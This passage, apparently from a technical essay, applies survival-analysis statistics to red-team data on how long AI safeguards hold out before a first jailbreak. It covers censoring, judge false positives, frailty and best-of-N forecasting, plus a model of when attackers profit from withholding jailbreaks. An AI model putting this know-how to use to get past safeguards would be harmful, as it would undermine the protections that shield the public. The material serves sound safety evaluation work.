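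If a jailbreak means getting a model to give help that its safeguards are *meant* to refuse, the dispute depends on what Anthropic meant them to refuse. Anthropic had deliberately set the filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones. Getting a request through that margin is literally a break, even if nobody gains anything dangerous. A developer who widens the margin increases the number of requests that would count as breaks, so the recorded time to first break could fall just as the model becomes harder to misuse. The wider margin also inconveniences users. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris complains that the new filter interrupts ordinary coding and debugging, and Anthropic concedes that it flags more harmless requests than before.

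An analyst would therefore have to record 9 to 12 June either as a break within three days or as no break, with observation ending after three days because Anthropic withdrew the model. Neither entry would include a measure of effort. Anthropic's account doesn't give the hours that Amazon's researchers spent, and Sacks mentions a partner "who was testing Fable" without saying when they started. The model that returned in July had a different filter, so FAR.AI's later test is evidence about another version.

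Anthropic and several other companies have since started drafting a severity scale. It would score a jailbreak on how much capability it adds, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could find it. This would make disputes like the one over Fable 5 easier to describe, but survival analysis needs an event that either happened or didn't, so someone would still have to decide what score counts as a break. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that the developers who now grade these findings have a reason to grade them leniently.

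### Which of these numbers can be compared?

| | Institute's expert tests | Constitutional Classifiers demonstration | FAR.AI leaderboard | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Unnamed leading systems | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with fixed filters | Four named models | Claude Fable 5 at launch |
| Attackers | The institute's red team | Members of the public | A program, plus one expert | Amazon researchers |
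| Effort | Expert hours | Estimated total hours | Dollars spent on queries | None recorded, only dates |
| Break | Universal jailbreak, by two different standards | One jailbreak for all eight questions | At least 75% of requests in a domain | Disputed |
| Result | 10 minutes to over 7 hours | One in about 3,700 hours | $58, $278 and two above $14,200 | A break within three days, or none |
| Missing | Most of the times, names, team sizes | Hours for each person | Labour, adaptive attacks | Effort, and the paper itself |

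The times in the table don't show how much stronger one system is than another. The institute's expert needed 7 hours to find a universal jailbreak and the public needed 3,700, but that doesn't mean Anthropic's classifiers were 500 times stronger than the institute's second system. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) explains the problem with this kind of comparison using attack success rates, the share of attacks that work. It treats each rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on a threat model with three parts: what counts as success, which harmful requests the attacker might make, and what resources and information the attacker has.

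A comparison is meaningful if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing, which Chouldechova and colleagues call *conceptual coherence*, and the tests measure them accurately, which they call *measurement validity*. In their example, comparing a new treatment's two-year survival rate with the old treatment's three-year rate would not be a fair way to judge the new one, and recruiting more patients would not help.

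The same argument applies to times. The chance that an attacker succeeds within t hours is 1 − S(t), so a survival curve gives a success rate for every amount of effort. If two records use different attackers or different definitions of a break, their curves measure different things at every t.

By this standard, the 500-fold comparison is incoherent because its two figures measure different things. One is the time taken by a single expert effort against biological safeguards. The other is the total time spent by hundreds of people, who mostly failed, on questions about chemical weapons with a grader to help them. These two kinds of hours can't be converted into each other or into FAR.AI's dollars.

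Comparisons within a single record are more reliable. FAR.AI's ranking of Grok 4.5 below Gemini 3.1 Pro is coherent because both models faced the same attacks, requests and judge. The judge missed 25% of real successes for Gemini and 23% for Grok 4.3, a difference too small to explain 63 universal jailbreaks against 18. The institute's times of 5 hours for biological requests and 10 minutes for others also come from one team testing one model. They are reasonable evidence that this model's protection was uneven, although each is a single measurement.

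Even these comparisons may favour developers who have worked with the testers before. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor to Anthropic's filters and thanks both the AI Security Institute and FAR.AI for attacking versions of it. If Anthropic repaired the flaws they found, the same testers would probably need longer to break its next model, but new testers with different methods might not.

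## How does survival analysis use attacks that ended without a jailbreak?

Suppose ten testers each have 40 hours to find a universal jailbreak in one fixed version of a model. Six succeed, after 3, 5, 9, 14, 22 and 31 hours. The other four search for the full 40 hours without finding one.

Averaging only the six successes gives 14 hours. This figure is too low because it leaves out the four people who had the most trouble, and it depends heavily on when testing stopped. If the developer had ended the exercise after 10 hours, there would have been three successes averaging under 6 hours, and the same model would have looked less than half as strong. Counting the four failures as breaks at hour 40 raises the average to 24.4 hours, which is still too low because those four needed more than 40 hours, perhaps far more.

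A better estimate uses exactly what each record establishes. Assume for now a constant hazard of λ per hour. A tester who breaks the system at hour t contributes λ × exp(−λt) to the probability of seeing this log. A tester who fails for 40 hours contributes exp(−40λ), the probability that the system survives that long. Multiplying all ten together gives

λ⁶ × exp(−244λ)

where 244 is the total number of hours worked, 84 by the testers who succeeded and 160 by those who didn't. The λ that makes this log most probable is 6/244, or about 0.025 breaks per hour, which means an average of about 41 hours per break. Including the failures has nearly tripled the estimate. But 41 hours is longer than anyone worked, so the figure is only as good as the assumption that hour 60 would be much like hour 6.

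### The Kaplan–Meier curve

Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published a way to avoid that assumption in 1958. At each hour when someone breaks the system, count the testers who were still trying just before, n, and the number who broke it, d. Then multiply:

S(t) = the product of (1 − d/n) over all break times up to t

| Hour of break | Still trying just before | Share who get past it unbroken | Survival so far |
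|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 5 | 9 | 8/9 | 80% |
| 9 | 8 | 7/8 | 70% |
| 14 | 7 | 6/7 | 60% |
| 22 | 6 | 5/6 | 50% |
| 31 | 5 | 4/5 | 40% |

The median time to first break is 22 hours. After hour 31, the curve stays at 40% until it ends at hour 40. We can't calculate the average time to a break from this curve, because it depends on what the last four testers would have done with more time. We can calculate the area under the curve up to hour 40, which is 24.4 hours. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses this measure under its usual name, restricted mean survival time. The 24.4 hours is too low as an average time to a break, but it is correct as the average time the system holds out within the first 40 hours.

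Ten testers don't pin the curve down very well. The standard formula for its variance, due to Major Greenwood, is

Var S(t) = S(t)² × the sum of d / (n(n − d)) over all break times up to t

and it leads to a 95% interval for survival at hour 40 that runs from about 12% to 67%. The constant-hazard model predicts 37%, so these data can't tell the two approaches apart.

So far the curve has offered no more than simple counting, but it becomes useful when people leave at different times. Say one of the four unsuccessful testers left at hour 10 for a family emergency. Only six people are then still trying at hour 14, so survival drops to 70% × 5/6, or 58%, then to 47% at hour 22 and 35% at hour 31. Three of the six people who stayed went on to break the system, and the method in effect gives the absent tester the same 50% chance. That is reasonable for a family emergency, but it wouldn't be if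 the tester had left because the work was hopeless.

### Comparing two versions

Now suppose the developer repairs the flaws and gives the new version to ten different testers of similar skill. Three break it, at hours 12, 27 and 36, and the other seven work all 40 hours without breaking it. Has the model become harder to break?

The *log-rank test* assumes that the old and new versions are equally hard to break. For each break, it calculates the probability that the break would occur on the old version, given how many testers were still trying on each. At hour 3, there are ten testers on each version, so the probability is 0.5. By hour 14, seven remain on the old version and nine on the new, so it is 7/16, or 0.44. Adding these probabilities over all nine breaks gives 3.7 expected breaks on the old version, compared with the 6 that happened. Dividing the squared difference by its variance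 gives 2.4. If the versions were equally hard to break, a difference at least that large would occur about 12% of the time. Halving the number of successful testers is therefore weak evidence of improvement when there are only ten testers in each group.

*Cox regression*, which the statistician David Cox introduced in 1972, estimates the size of the difference:

h(t | x) = h₀(t) × exp(βx)

Here x is 0 for the old version and 1 for the new, h₀(t) is the old version's hazard, which can take any shape, and exp(β) is the *hazard ratio*. Cox's trick was to ask only who broke the system at each break time, given that somebody did. If n₀ testers are still working on the old version and n₁ on the new, the chance that the break falls on the new one is

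r × n₁ / (n₀ + r × n₁), where r is the hazard ratio

The unknown h₀(t) cancels out. For the invented data, the best estimate of r is 0.35, with a 95% interval from about 0.09 to 1.4. At any given hour, a tester who hasn't yet succeeded is therefore estimated to be about a third as likely to break the new version as the old one, though the interval runs from about a tenth as likely to somewhat more likely.

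A single hazard ratio makes sense only if it stays constant over time, and with jailbreaks it may well change. A repair that blocks well-known tricks could cut the hazard sharply in the first few hours but do nothing in the thirtieth. In *Time-To-Inconsistency*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) asked nine language models questions, pressed them with up to eight follow-ups designed to make them abandon correct answers, and timed the first wrong answer over 36,951 turns of conversation. The hazard ratios for several measures of how far the conversation had drifted changed over time. Cox models still correctly predicted which of two conversations would fail first about 86% of the time, nearly as often as the best alternative. But their predicted survival probabilities had almost twice the error of models in which each factor stretches or shrinks the time to failure instead of multiplying the hazard.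 The drift results may not carry over from wrong answers to jailbreaks, but it is still important to check that a hazard ratio is constant before quoting it.

When effort is counted in whole attempts, a simpler alternative is to treat each attempt as a yes-or-no outcome and fit an ordinary logistic regression, with a separate term for the first attempt, the second and so on. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* does this for agents over 20 steps. This approach avoids the difficulty of handling ties, which are common because hundreds of runs can all break on attempt 1.

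### Survival curves for real jailbreaks

Two studies from 2026 apply these methods to jailbreaks. *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis* (Topol, 2026) tested three small models on 60 harmful requests, 20 from each of three categories. It repeated each request word for word to each model until the model complied or ten attempts had failed. Another language model judged the answers.

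| Model | Requests that broke it | Survival after 5 tries | Survival after 10 tries | Median reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 52% | 57% | 48% | 2 tries |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 10% | 92% | 90% | 2 tries |
| Qwen 3 (4B) | 7% | 97% | 93% | 6 tries |

The log-rank test found a clear difference between Phi-3 Mini and the other two models (p < 0.0001), but no significant difference between Llama and Qwen (p = 0.48). A plain comparison of success rates would have led to the same conclusion.

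The medians in the last column can't be right. Llama's curve never falls below 90%, so it has no median within ten tries, and Phi-3 Mini's curve is still at 57% after five tries, so its median must be more than five. Topol appears to have taken the median of the successful runs alone, which is the same mistake as reporting 14 hours in the invented example. By these medians, the two models typically last equally long, although Llama resisted 54 of the 60 requests and Phi-3 Mini resisted 29.

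Topol also found that Phi-3 Mini's hazard fell over successive tries and interpreted the early peak as a window in which its safeguards weaken. A mixture of easy and hard requests would produce the same pattern without any change in the model.

Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful to a Fault*, ran a larger experiment on agents, models that can carry out tasks with software tools. They worded 44 harmful scenarios in four ways each, for 176 prompts. An automated attacker tried up to ten strategies per prompt, each lasting up to ten turns, and stopped at the first success. An attack counted as a break only if the agent completed every step of the attacker's plan. Within ten strategies, the attacker broke Qwen3-Next on 83% to 87% of the English prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 26% to 32%, depending on whether the prompts included hints about the tools.

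To combine how often and how early an agent breaks, Talokar and colleagues propose *Restricted Mean Jailbreak Discovery*. It adds up the share of prompts that have produced a break after one strategy, after two, and so on up to the limit:

RMJD = D(1) + D(2) + … + D(10), where D(s) = 1 − S(s)

In the invented example, the measure applied to hours gives 16.2 out of a possible 40 for the old version and 4.8 for the repaired one. The old version's score would be 24 if all six breaks had come in the first hour and 0.6 if they had all come in the last, while the ordinary success rate would be 60% in both cases. But the score depends on the limit, so one calculated with a limit of ten strategies can't be compared with one calculated with a limit of twenty.

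They also used Cox regression to test whether attacks work better in some languages than in others. Each harmful request had its own baseline hazard, so a request was compared only with itself in another language. Otherwise, a few very easy requests could have dominated the result. Of the 18 hazard ratios relative to English (three models, six languages), five had 95% intervals that excluded 1. Gemini 3 Flash was easier to break in French, Ukrainian and Urdu, Qwen3-Next was harder to break in Hindi and Telugu, and GPT-5.1 showed no clear difference.

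About one of the 18 intervals would exclude 1 by chance alone, so the French (1.04 to 1.64) and Hindi (0.62 to 0.98) intervals are weak evidence. The Telugu interval (0.44 to 0.74) is stronger evidence. But the conversations suggest that Qwen3-Next often failed to finish the task in those languages because it misused its tools, and a low hazard can reflect this kind of incompetence rather than good safeguards. The four wordings of each scenario also resemble one another, so intervals that treat the 176 trials as independent will be too narrow.

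### Fixing the stopping point in advance

A tester can choose when to give up, but an automated test can set the stopping point in advance. Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) do this in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, where they count how many responses a model gives to a prompt before the first unsafe one. For a well-trained model that number might be a million, while the budget allows perhaps ten responses per prompt, so nearly every run is censored. They therefore look for a lower bound that holds for 90% of new prompts, rather than estimating the number itself.

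The method starts with a model that predicts, for each prompt, a lower bound on the number of responses sampled before an unsafe one appears. It then samples responses to a separate set of prompts, estimates how often an unsafe response comes before the predicted bound, and adjusts the bounds until that estimate is at most 10%. To save money, each prompt is either run all the way to its bound or not run at all, because a run that stops partway without an unsafe response can't show whether the bound holds. The prompts to run are chosen at random, and each is weighted by the inverse of its chance of selection. For example, if each of 1,000 prompts has a one-in-four chance of selection and 20 of the selected prompts produce an unsafe response before their bounds, those 20 represent 80 prompts, and the estimated failure rate is 8%.

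The lottery may depend on the prompt but not on the model's responses. The same rule would help a human red team. A manager could give biology specialists longer contracts from the outset, as long as the analysis accounts for specialism, but could not extend the contract of whoever seems close to a breakthrough.

Davidov and colleagues tested the method on 99,442 prompts with about 30 million responses from a small Llama model, and the bounds held for close to 90% of prompts at every budget they tried. Unusually, the guarantee doesn't require successive responses to one prompt to be independent. It does require new prompts to come from the same source as the old ones, and attackers have good reason to write different ones. The 90% is also an average over all prompts, so a developer can't pick out the prompts with the highest bounds and assume that the bounds hold for 90% of those. The unsafe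 responses in the experiment were sentences that a classifier labelled toxic, so nobody has yet shown that the method works for jailbreaks of well-defended models.

### Testers who stop for a reason

Topol calls the runs that ended after ten tries without a jailbreak "informative" because they are evidence that the model resists attack. They are informative in the everyday sense, but in survival analysis, *informative censoring* is censoring whose cause is related to how soon a break would have come. A limit of ten tries for every request, set beforehand, is a textbook case of non-informative censoring, and Topol's limitations section assumes that the censoring is non-informative.

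Informative censoring can badly distort a Kaplan–Meier curve. If the four of the original ten testers who never succeeded had run out of ideas and quit at hour 10, the six successes would be unchanged, but only three people would still be trying at hour 14. Estimated survival would then fall from 70% to 47% at hour 14, to 23% at hour 22, and to zero at hour 31, when the last tester succeeds. The curve would put the chance of a tester breaking the system within 31 hours at 100%, although four of the ten would have failed even with 40.

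Bans can cause the opposite error. Suppose the developer's monitors suspend three testers one hour before they would have succeeded, at hours 13, 21 and 30. The recorded breaks stop at hour 9, the curve stays at 70%, and the model looks much stronger than it would if the same people had fresh accounts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of automated judges, left out commercial models partly because harmful queries often led to account suspensions, which could have interrupted runs and biased the results.

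How to record a ban depends on the question. A study of filter strength should treat a ban as censoring, which is probably informative. If the study covers the whole system, including the monitors, the ban is one of the safeguards being tested. The tester should then be allowed to open another account, and the log should include the time that takes.

Replacing the model partway through is harmless if the reason is unrelated to the attackers' progress, as when the developer releases a new version every Monday. But if the developer replaces it in an emergency because monitoring showed an attacker getting close, the replacement cuts off the attempts that were about to succeed. The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 followed a reported jailbreak, so treating it as ordinary censoring would ignore its cause. Unannounced updates are worse, because the log then mixes two versions with no record of when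 the switch happened. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites such updates as another reason to avoid commercial models.

### Jailbreaks that nobody reports

An attacker who succeeds and keeps quiet leaves a log that looks like a failure, or no log at all. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, an essay from July 2026, uses a toy model to work out when an attacker would benefit from staying silent. Using a jailbreak now could reveal the flaw and lead to a fix. If the attacker waits, they may be able to use it on a more capable model, where it would be more valuable, but someone may fix the flaw first.

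Let h be the half-life of an unused jailbreak in months, and τ the number of months in which model capability doubles. The essay assumes that each doubling adds the same amount of value again, so a jailbreak worth $100 today would be worth $200 after one doubling and $300 after two. The expected value of waiting Δ months, relative to using the jailbreak now, is then

U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ)

and setting the derivative to zero gives the best time to wait:

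Δ* = h / ln 2 − τ, or zero if that is negative

The essay sets τ to 4.3 months, the evaluation group METR's estimate of the doubling time for the length of tasks that models can complete. With that value, an attacker does best to use the jailbreak at once if its half-life is below about three months. The best wait is a little over four months for a half-life of six months, and 13 months for a half-life of a year. After 13 months, the jailbreak has slightly less than an even chance of still working, but it would be worth about four times as much if it does, so waiting nearly doubles its expected value.

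The conclusion depends mostly on h, which nobody has measured for jailbreaks. Secret software exploits can last for years, but they don't face filters that a developer may retrain overnight. The essay's other main assumptions are that attackers plan this carefully and that developers fix the flaws they find. The essay acknowledges that the second is false for some models, which remain open to well-known jailbreaks. The linear growth in value is also a guess, and the length of tasks a model can complete may be a poor guide to how much a criminal could earn from it. The model also leaves out rewards for reporting. If a jailbreak is worth $100 now and $190 if the attacker waits, any bounty above $190 should persuade a purely selfish attacker to report it.

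The practical worry with first-break data is that the log may leave out some attackers. Contractors whose pay depends on reporting successes have little reason to hide them. Members of the public in an open challenge may have more reason to, and the most capable criminals may never take part. A survival curve from paid testers can still be a sound estimate for paid testers, but it doesn't cover attackers who hide their successes or never take part.

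### What an incomplete log still establishes

An analyst generally can't tell from the data whether the censoring was informative. *Bounds for the regression parameters in dependently censored survival models* (Willems, Beyhum and Van Keilegom, 2025) traces this result to Anastasios Tsiatis, who showed in 1975 that the same observed data can arise from very different relationships between the time of the event and the time of censoring. For example, if four testers left at hour 10, the log would look the same whether they were stuck or about to succeed.

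Some conclusions survive anyway. Bounds that Arthur Peterson derived in 1976 require no assumption about why people left:

share seen to break by hour t ≤ true share broken by hour t ≤ share seen to break or leave by hour t

On the left, everyone who left early would have failed for the rest of the time. On the right, they would all have succeeded. Turned round into survival at hour 40, the bounds give the following results for the ten testers:

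| What happened | Kaplan–Meier estimate | Bounds | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone stayed until a break or hour 40 | 40% | 40% to 40% | 40% |
| Four stuck testers quit at hour 10 | 0% | 0% to 40% | 40% |
| Monitors banned three who were about to succeed | 70% | 40% to 70% | 40% |

The truth is within the bounds every time, while the Kaplan–Meier estimate is at the wrong end of them in both damaged logs. (The bounds describe only these ten people. Applying them to other testers adds the usual sampling error.)

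Willems and colleagues describe Peterson's bounds as generally too wide to be informative, and they narrow them by combining information across people with different known characteristics. In *Partial Identification of Survival Prediction Performance under Dependent Right Censoring*, Komiyama and Matsuda (2026) derive similar bounds for the accuracy of models that predict survival times. They show that only people who leave before the end of the evaluation period can widen the bounds. They applied their method to three real data sets, and only the one on mortgage repayments, which had little censoring, supported the standard method's ranking of models. In the other two, the data alone were not enough to determine which model was better.

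Comparisons between jailbreak tests have the same weakness. Three of the ten testers broke the repaired version, compared with six for the old one. If four of the seven who failed had quit early, anywhere from 30% to 70% of the testers might have broken the repaired version had they all stayed for 40 hours, so the developer couldn't say whether the repair had helped even those ten people. It would be safer to compare the versions at an hour that nearly everybody reached, or to pay testers to stay until the end.

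These bounds can be wrong if testers lie. A tester who finds a jailbreak at hour 20 but reports 40 hours without one is counted as a known survivor, so the upper bound on the share broken will be too low. The lower bound still holds as long as every recorded break was real.

### False breaks

Automated tests usually leave that decision to another language model, which reads each response and judges whether it gives forbidden help. A judge with a small error rate can do a lot of damage to first-break data, because the test stops at the first response it flags. If the judge wrongly flags a fraction f of harmless responses, independently each time, then after K attempts on an unbreakable model

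P(at least one false break) = 1 − (1 − f)^K

If a judge wrongly flags 1% of refusals as jailbreaks, the chance of recording at least one false break is 10% after ten attempts, 39% after 50 and 63% after 100. Across Topol's 60 requests, such a judge would be expected to record five or six false breaks for a model that never complied. Topol recorded six breaks for Llama and four for Qwen. Its judge disagreed with human labels on 17% of a separate set of responses, but that figure includes missed jailbreaks as well as false alarms, so the judge's false-positive rate is unknown.

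False breaks distort the results most for the strongest models. If the true chance of a break is 10% per attempt, a 1% false-positive rate raises the apparent hazard only to 10.9%. If the true chance is 0.1%, the apparent hazard is 1.1%, and ten out of eleven recorded breaks are false. A judge that misses a third of successful breaks, as FAR.AI's did for biology, makes a constant hazard look a third lower and the average time to a break look 50% longer.

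Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the formula above and show how much the choice of judge can matter. They sent 50 harmful requests to an older Llama model 100 times each, without changing the wording. A check for standard refusal phrases found at least one success for every request. A trained classifier found one for 80% of the requests, and a language model with detailed scoring instructions found one for 50%. One of the researchers read the responses informally and put the figure at about 42%. Depending on the judge, the survival curve after 100 attempts would end at zero, 20% or 50%. Some of the supposed successes were incoherent text that contained no refusal.

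*A Coin Flip for Safety* compared four automated judges with 6,642 human labels and found that the judges did little better than chance on average. In one of the cases studied, correcting for false positives moved an attack that depends on taking many samples from the highest success rate to the lowest. The test was hard, though, because it included only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. Talokar and colleagues also had people check their automated judging, and report that in a sample of 260 steps the judge had marked as completed, 99% were genuine. Judges evidently vary in accuracy, so each one needs checking on the kind of attack and model it will face.

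*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) adjusted its success rates for the judge's false positives and still found repeated sampling far more effective than a single try. Most of the successful runs contained several harmful responses, so they didn't depend on one doubtful judgement.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged responses instead of stopping at the first. For survival analysis, the test could continue after each flag while a person reads the flagged responses in order. The first one the person confirms as a jailbreak would give the time to first break. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of unsuccessful attempts, the person would have about one extra response to read per 100 such attempts, which is manageable even in a large test. Someone would also have to read a random sample of the unflagged responses to find successes that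 the judge missed.

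## How do differences among attackers and among requests change the estimate?

The calculations so far mostly treated testers as equally likely to succeed, which real ones are not. Imagine that one attacker in ten breaks a system at a rate of 0.1 per hour and the other nine at 0.001 per hour. The developer changes nothing for 40 hours, nobody learns or gets tired, and each attacker stops after one break. Everyone's own hazard stays constant, but the hazard for the group falls:

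| Hours worked | Attackers still trying | Fast attackers among them | Group hazard per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10% | 0.0109 |
| 10 | 93% | 4.0% | 0.0049 |
| 20 | 90% | 1.5% | 0.0025 |
| 40 | 87% | 0.2% | 0.0012 |

By hour 40 nearly all the fast attackers have succeeded and left, so the group's hazard has dropped by 89% even though the system is just as weak as it was at the start.

If the developer had been repairing flaws during those 40 hours, the same log would look like evidence that few flaws remained, and that might be true. The break times alone can't show whether the system hardened or the attackers differed, because identical attackers facing a system that hardened along this curve would produce the same times. *Shared Frailty Models Based on Cancer Data* (2021) makes the same point about patients, that a falling hazard may only mean that the high-risk people have gone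 and a safer group remains. According to *Measuring and modeling interventions in aging* (2018), hazards also slow down in most lifespan data from laboratory organisms.

A developer can investigate why the hazard fell by bringing in new attackers from the same population. If their hazard starts near 0.0109 again, the earlier fall came from the fast attackers leaving. If it starts near 0.0012, the repairs probably worked. Having the same testers attack several systems also helps, because a tester who is quick on all of them is probably more skilled.

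### Frailty

Statisticians call such a hidden difference in hazard *frailty*, a term that *Long-Term Dagum-PVF Frailty Regression Model* (2023) credits to James Vaupel and colleagues. Each attacker has a fixed number z that multiplies a shared baseline hazard h₀(t):

h(t | z) = z × h₀(t)

S(t | z) = exp(−z × H₀(t)), where H₀(t) is the baseline hazard added up to time t

The group's survival curve is the average of the individual curves, and its hazard at time t is

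(average z among those still trying at t) × h₀(t)

In the example, h₀ is 0.001, and z is 100 for the fast attackers and 1 for the rest. The average z among attackers who have not yet broken the model falls from 10.9 at the start to 1.2 after 40 hours, because attackers with a high z tend to break it sooner.

Frailty can also hide the effect of a repair. Suppose a repair makes the system five times harder for everyone, so that the two hazards become 0.02 and 0.0002. At the start, the old version's group hazard is five times the new one's. By hour 40 the ratio is only 1.05, because nearly half of the fast attackers on the repaired version are still trying, while almost all of those on the old version have finished. An analyst looking only at hour 40 would conclude that the repair had done nothing. *Nonproportional hazards and unobserved heterogeneity in clustered survival data* plots the same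 shrinkage for several distributions of frailty, also starting from a true ratio of five. A Cox model that ignores frailty would give a single ratio somewhere between the early and late values.

To fit a frailty model, an analyst has to choose a distribution for z. A common choice is the gamma distribution, with mean 1 and variance v, which gives

S(t) = (1 + v × H₀(t))^(−1/v)

With a constant baseline hazard, this curve eventually falls as a power of t instead of exponentially, because a few survivors last a very long time.

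Changing v can affect the data in the same way as changing the shape of h₀. Putter and Andersen (2026), in *No cure for cure models*, recall that a frailty model for single events can't be identified without covariates, which are recorded characteristics such as an attacker's experience. It can be identified with covariates if their effects on the hazard are proportional, but some departures from proportionality are indistinguishable from frailty.

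Describing each attacker with one number is also crude. *Rethinking Individual Risk and Aggregation in Survival Analysis* (2026) points out that this number, the frailty, can't represent differences in the timing or shape of a hazard. A novice who needs ten hours to learn the basics and an expert who runs out of ideas after ten hours differ in this way. Frailty models are useful for correcting an estimate about the group, but they don't identify which kinds of attacker it contains.

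### Requests that may never break

Attackers are one source of variation, and the forbidden requests they try are another. Some requests may never succeed at all. A *cure model*, named after patients whose disease never returns, allows for this:

S(t) = π + (1 − π) × S_u(t)

Here π is the share that will never break, and S_u(t) is the survival function for the rest. This model matches Littlewood and colleagues' suggestion that some systems might never yield to an attacker. Putter and Andersen note that it is a frailty model in which z is either 0 or 1.

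The survival curve then levels off at π, but π can't be read reliably off the flat part, because requests that break very rarely can look the same as requests that never break. For example, two sets of requests might each have 20% left after the easy ones have fallen. In the first set, those 20% can never break, while in the second, each attempt on one of them has a one-in-a-million chance of success. After 10,000 attempts per request, 20.0% of the first set and about 19.8% of the second are still unbroken, a difference that no ordinary benchmark could detect. After ten million attempts per request, 20% of the first set and essentially none of the second remain unbroken.

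Putter and Andersen show that a false plateau can pass standard tests. They simulated 5,000 event times in a population where nobody was immune and the hazard rose and fell in waves. When they ended observation between times 2 and 3, in a trough of the hazard, the survival curves flattened at about 55%. The tests indicated both that a plateau existed and that observation had lasted long enough to measure it. When they extended observation of the same data to between times 6 and 7, again in a trough, the curves flattened at about 25% and the tests gave the same result.

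They admit that the example looks contrived, but it seems less so for jailbreaks, where someone may publish a new technique just after everyone else has run out of ideas.

Yuen and Musta (2026), in *Testing for Sufficient Follow‐Up in Survival Data With a Cure Fraction*, are less pessimistic about cure models, although they agree that the usual tests perform poorly. They propose a looser standard, which a study meets if a susceptible patient has less than, say, a 1% chance of having the event after the study ends. Their test assumes that events keep getting rarer towards the end, which rules out waves. The user also has to name a time after which an event would be almost impossible. A cancer specialist can choose that time using years of relapse records, but nobody has comparable records for jailbreaks.

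Putter and Andersen prefer not to estimate what happens as time goes to infinity. They instead estimate the chance that the event happens by a stated date, allowing for other events that could end the wait first. For jailbreaks, this is the chance that someone breaks this version before the developer replaces it. A developer deciding on a release needs that number more than π.

### From 100 attempts to 1,000

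Automated tests usually report ASR@N, the share of forbidden requests on which at least one of N attempts succeeds. The share still unbroken after N attempts, 1 − ASR@N, is the survival function.

A tester who can make only 100 attempts per request may want to know what an attacker could achieve with 1,000. Estimating each request's chance of success from its own results and extrapolating fails for the requests that matter most, which are those that never broke in 100 attempts. Their estimated chance of success is zero, so they never break in the forecast, no matter how many attempts the attacker makes.

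Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, instead estimate how the chances vary across the whole set of requests. If one request has a chance θ per attempt and the attempts are independent, it survives N of them with probability

(1 − θ)^N

They assume that θ follows a beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

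θ^(α−1) × (1 − θ)^(β−1)

Averaging the survival probability over that distribution gives

1 − ASR@N = Γ(α + β) × Γ(β + N) / (Γ(β) × Γ(α + β + N))

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For large N this simplifies to

1 − ASR@N ≈ C × N^(−α), with C = Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)

The unbroken share follows a power law because the requests still unbroken after N attempts are mostly those whose chance of breaking on each attempt is below about 1/N. When N is large, the beta distribution puts a share of requests proportional to (1/N)^α below that point. A small α means many very hard requests and a slow decline. Each request's own hazard is constant, but the group's hazard on the next attempt is α / (α + β + N), which falls as N grows for the same reason as with the mixed attackers.

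The constant C drops out if the tester already knows the result at n attempts:

1 − ASR@N ≈ (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

Say 60% of requests have broken after 100 attempts and α is 0.3. The unbroken share at 1,000 attempts is then 40% × 0.1^0.3, or 20%, so the forecast is that 80% will have broken. Each tenfold increase in attempts halves what is left. Reaching 95% would take about 102,000 attempts per request, compared with 800 if α were 1. (Feng and colleagues say in one passage that a small α makes risk grow quickly and keeps the required budget modest. Their own formula implies the opposite.)

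The method was tested with three automated attacks on two models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 mini, using 159 requests from the public benchmark HarmBench. Two automated judges scored the results, giving 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. Each request was attempted 10,000 times to measure the true ASR@1000, and the method was then used to predict that value from 100 of those attempts.

The abstract gives an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. The introduction gives 1.25 instead of 1.66 for the same test, but the 12 individual errors average 1.66.

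That result is impressive, but the average makes it look better than it is. In several combinations nearly every request had broken by 1,000 attempts, which left little room for error in percentage points. The share of requests still unbroken is more informative about remaining weakness. In one combination, the method predicted that 17.5% of requests would still be unbroken, and the actual share was 11.4%. In another, it predicted 3.6% and the actual share was 1.3%. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their method underestimates ASR@N more often than it overestimates it, and a developer would probably prefer the reverse.

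The fitted α ranged from 0.15 to 1.44. A tenfold increase in attempts would break about 29% of the remaining requests at the lowest α and 96% at the highest. Because of this variation, the ranking of two attacks can change as attempts increase. Against GPT-4.1 mini, an attack that did worse than another on the first try was ahead by the fifteenth. The beta distribution fitted acceptably in nine of the 12 combinations. The poor fits tended to occur where too many requests had success rates close to zero or one.

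Feng and colleagues also offer a version with a cured fraction:

ASR@N = (1 − π) × (1 − C × N^(−α))

If half of the unbroken 40% in the worked example could never break and the other half followed the same law, the forecast for 1,000 attempts would be 70% instead of 80%, and ASR@N would never exceed 80%.

They found that a tester with a limited number of attempts should usually spread them over more requests. In simulations with 10,000 attempts, they estimated α most precisely with about ten attempts on each of 1,000 requests. Repeated attempts on one request give a lot of information about that request but little about how requests differ.

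An attacker's chance of success also depends on whether they repeat one request or try many. With the parameters fitted to one attack on GPT-4.1 mini, ten attempts at a single randomly chosen request succeed at least once about 50% of the time. Ten attempts at ten different requests do so about 80% of the time, because the attacker doesn't spend every attempt on a request that may be hard. The chance that every attempt fails follows the power law for an attacker who wants a particular answer, but falls exponentially for one who would accept any forbidden answer.

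### The argument about the tail

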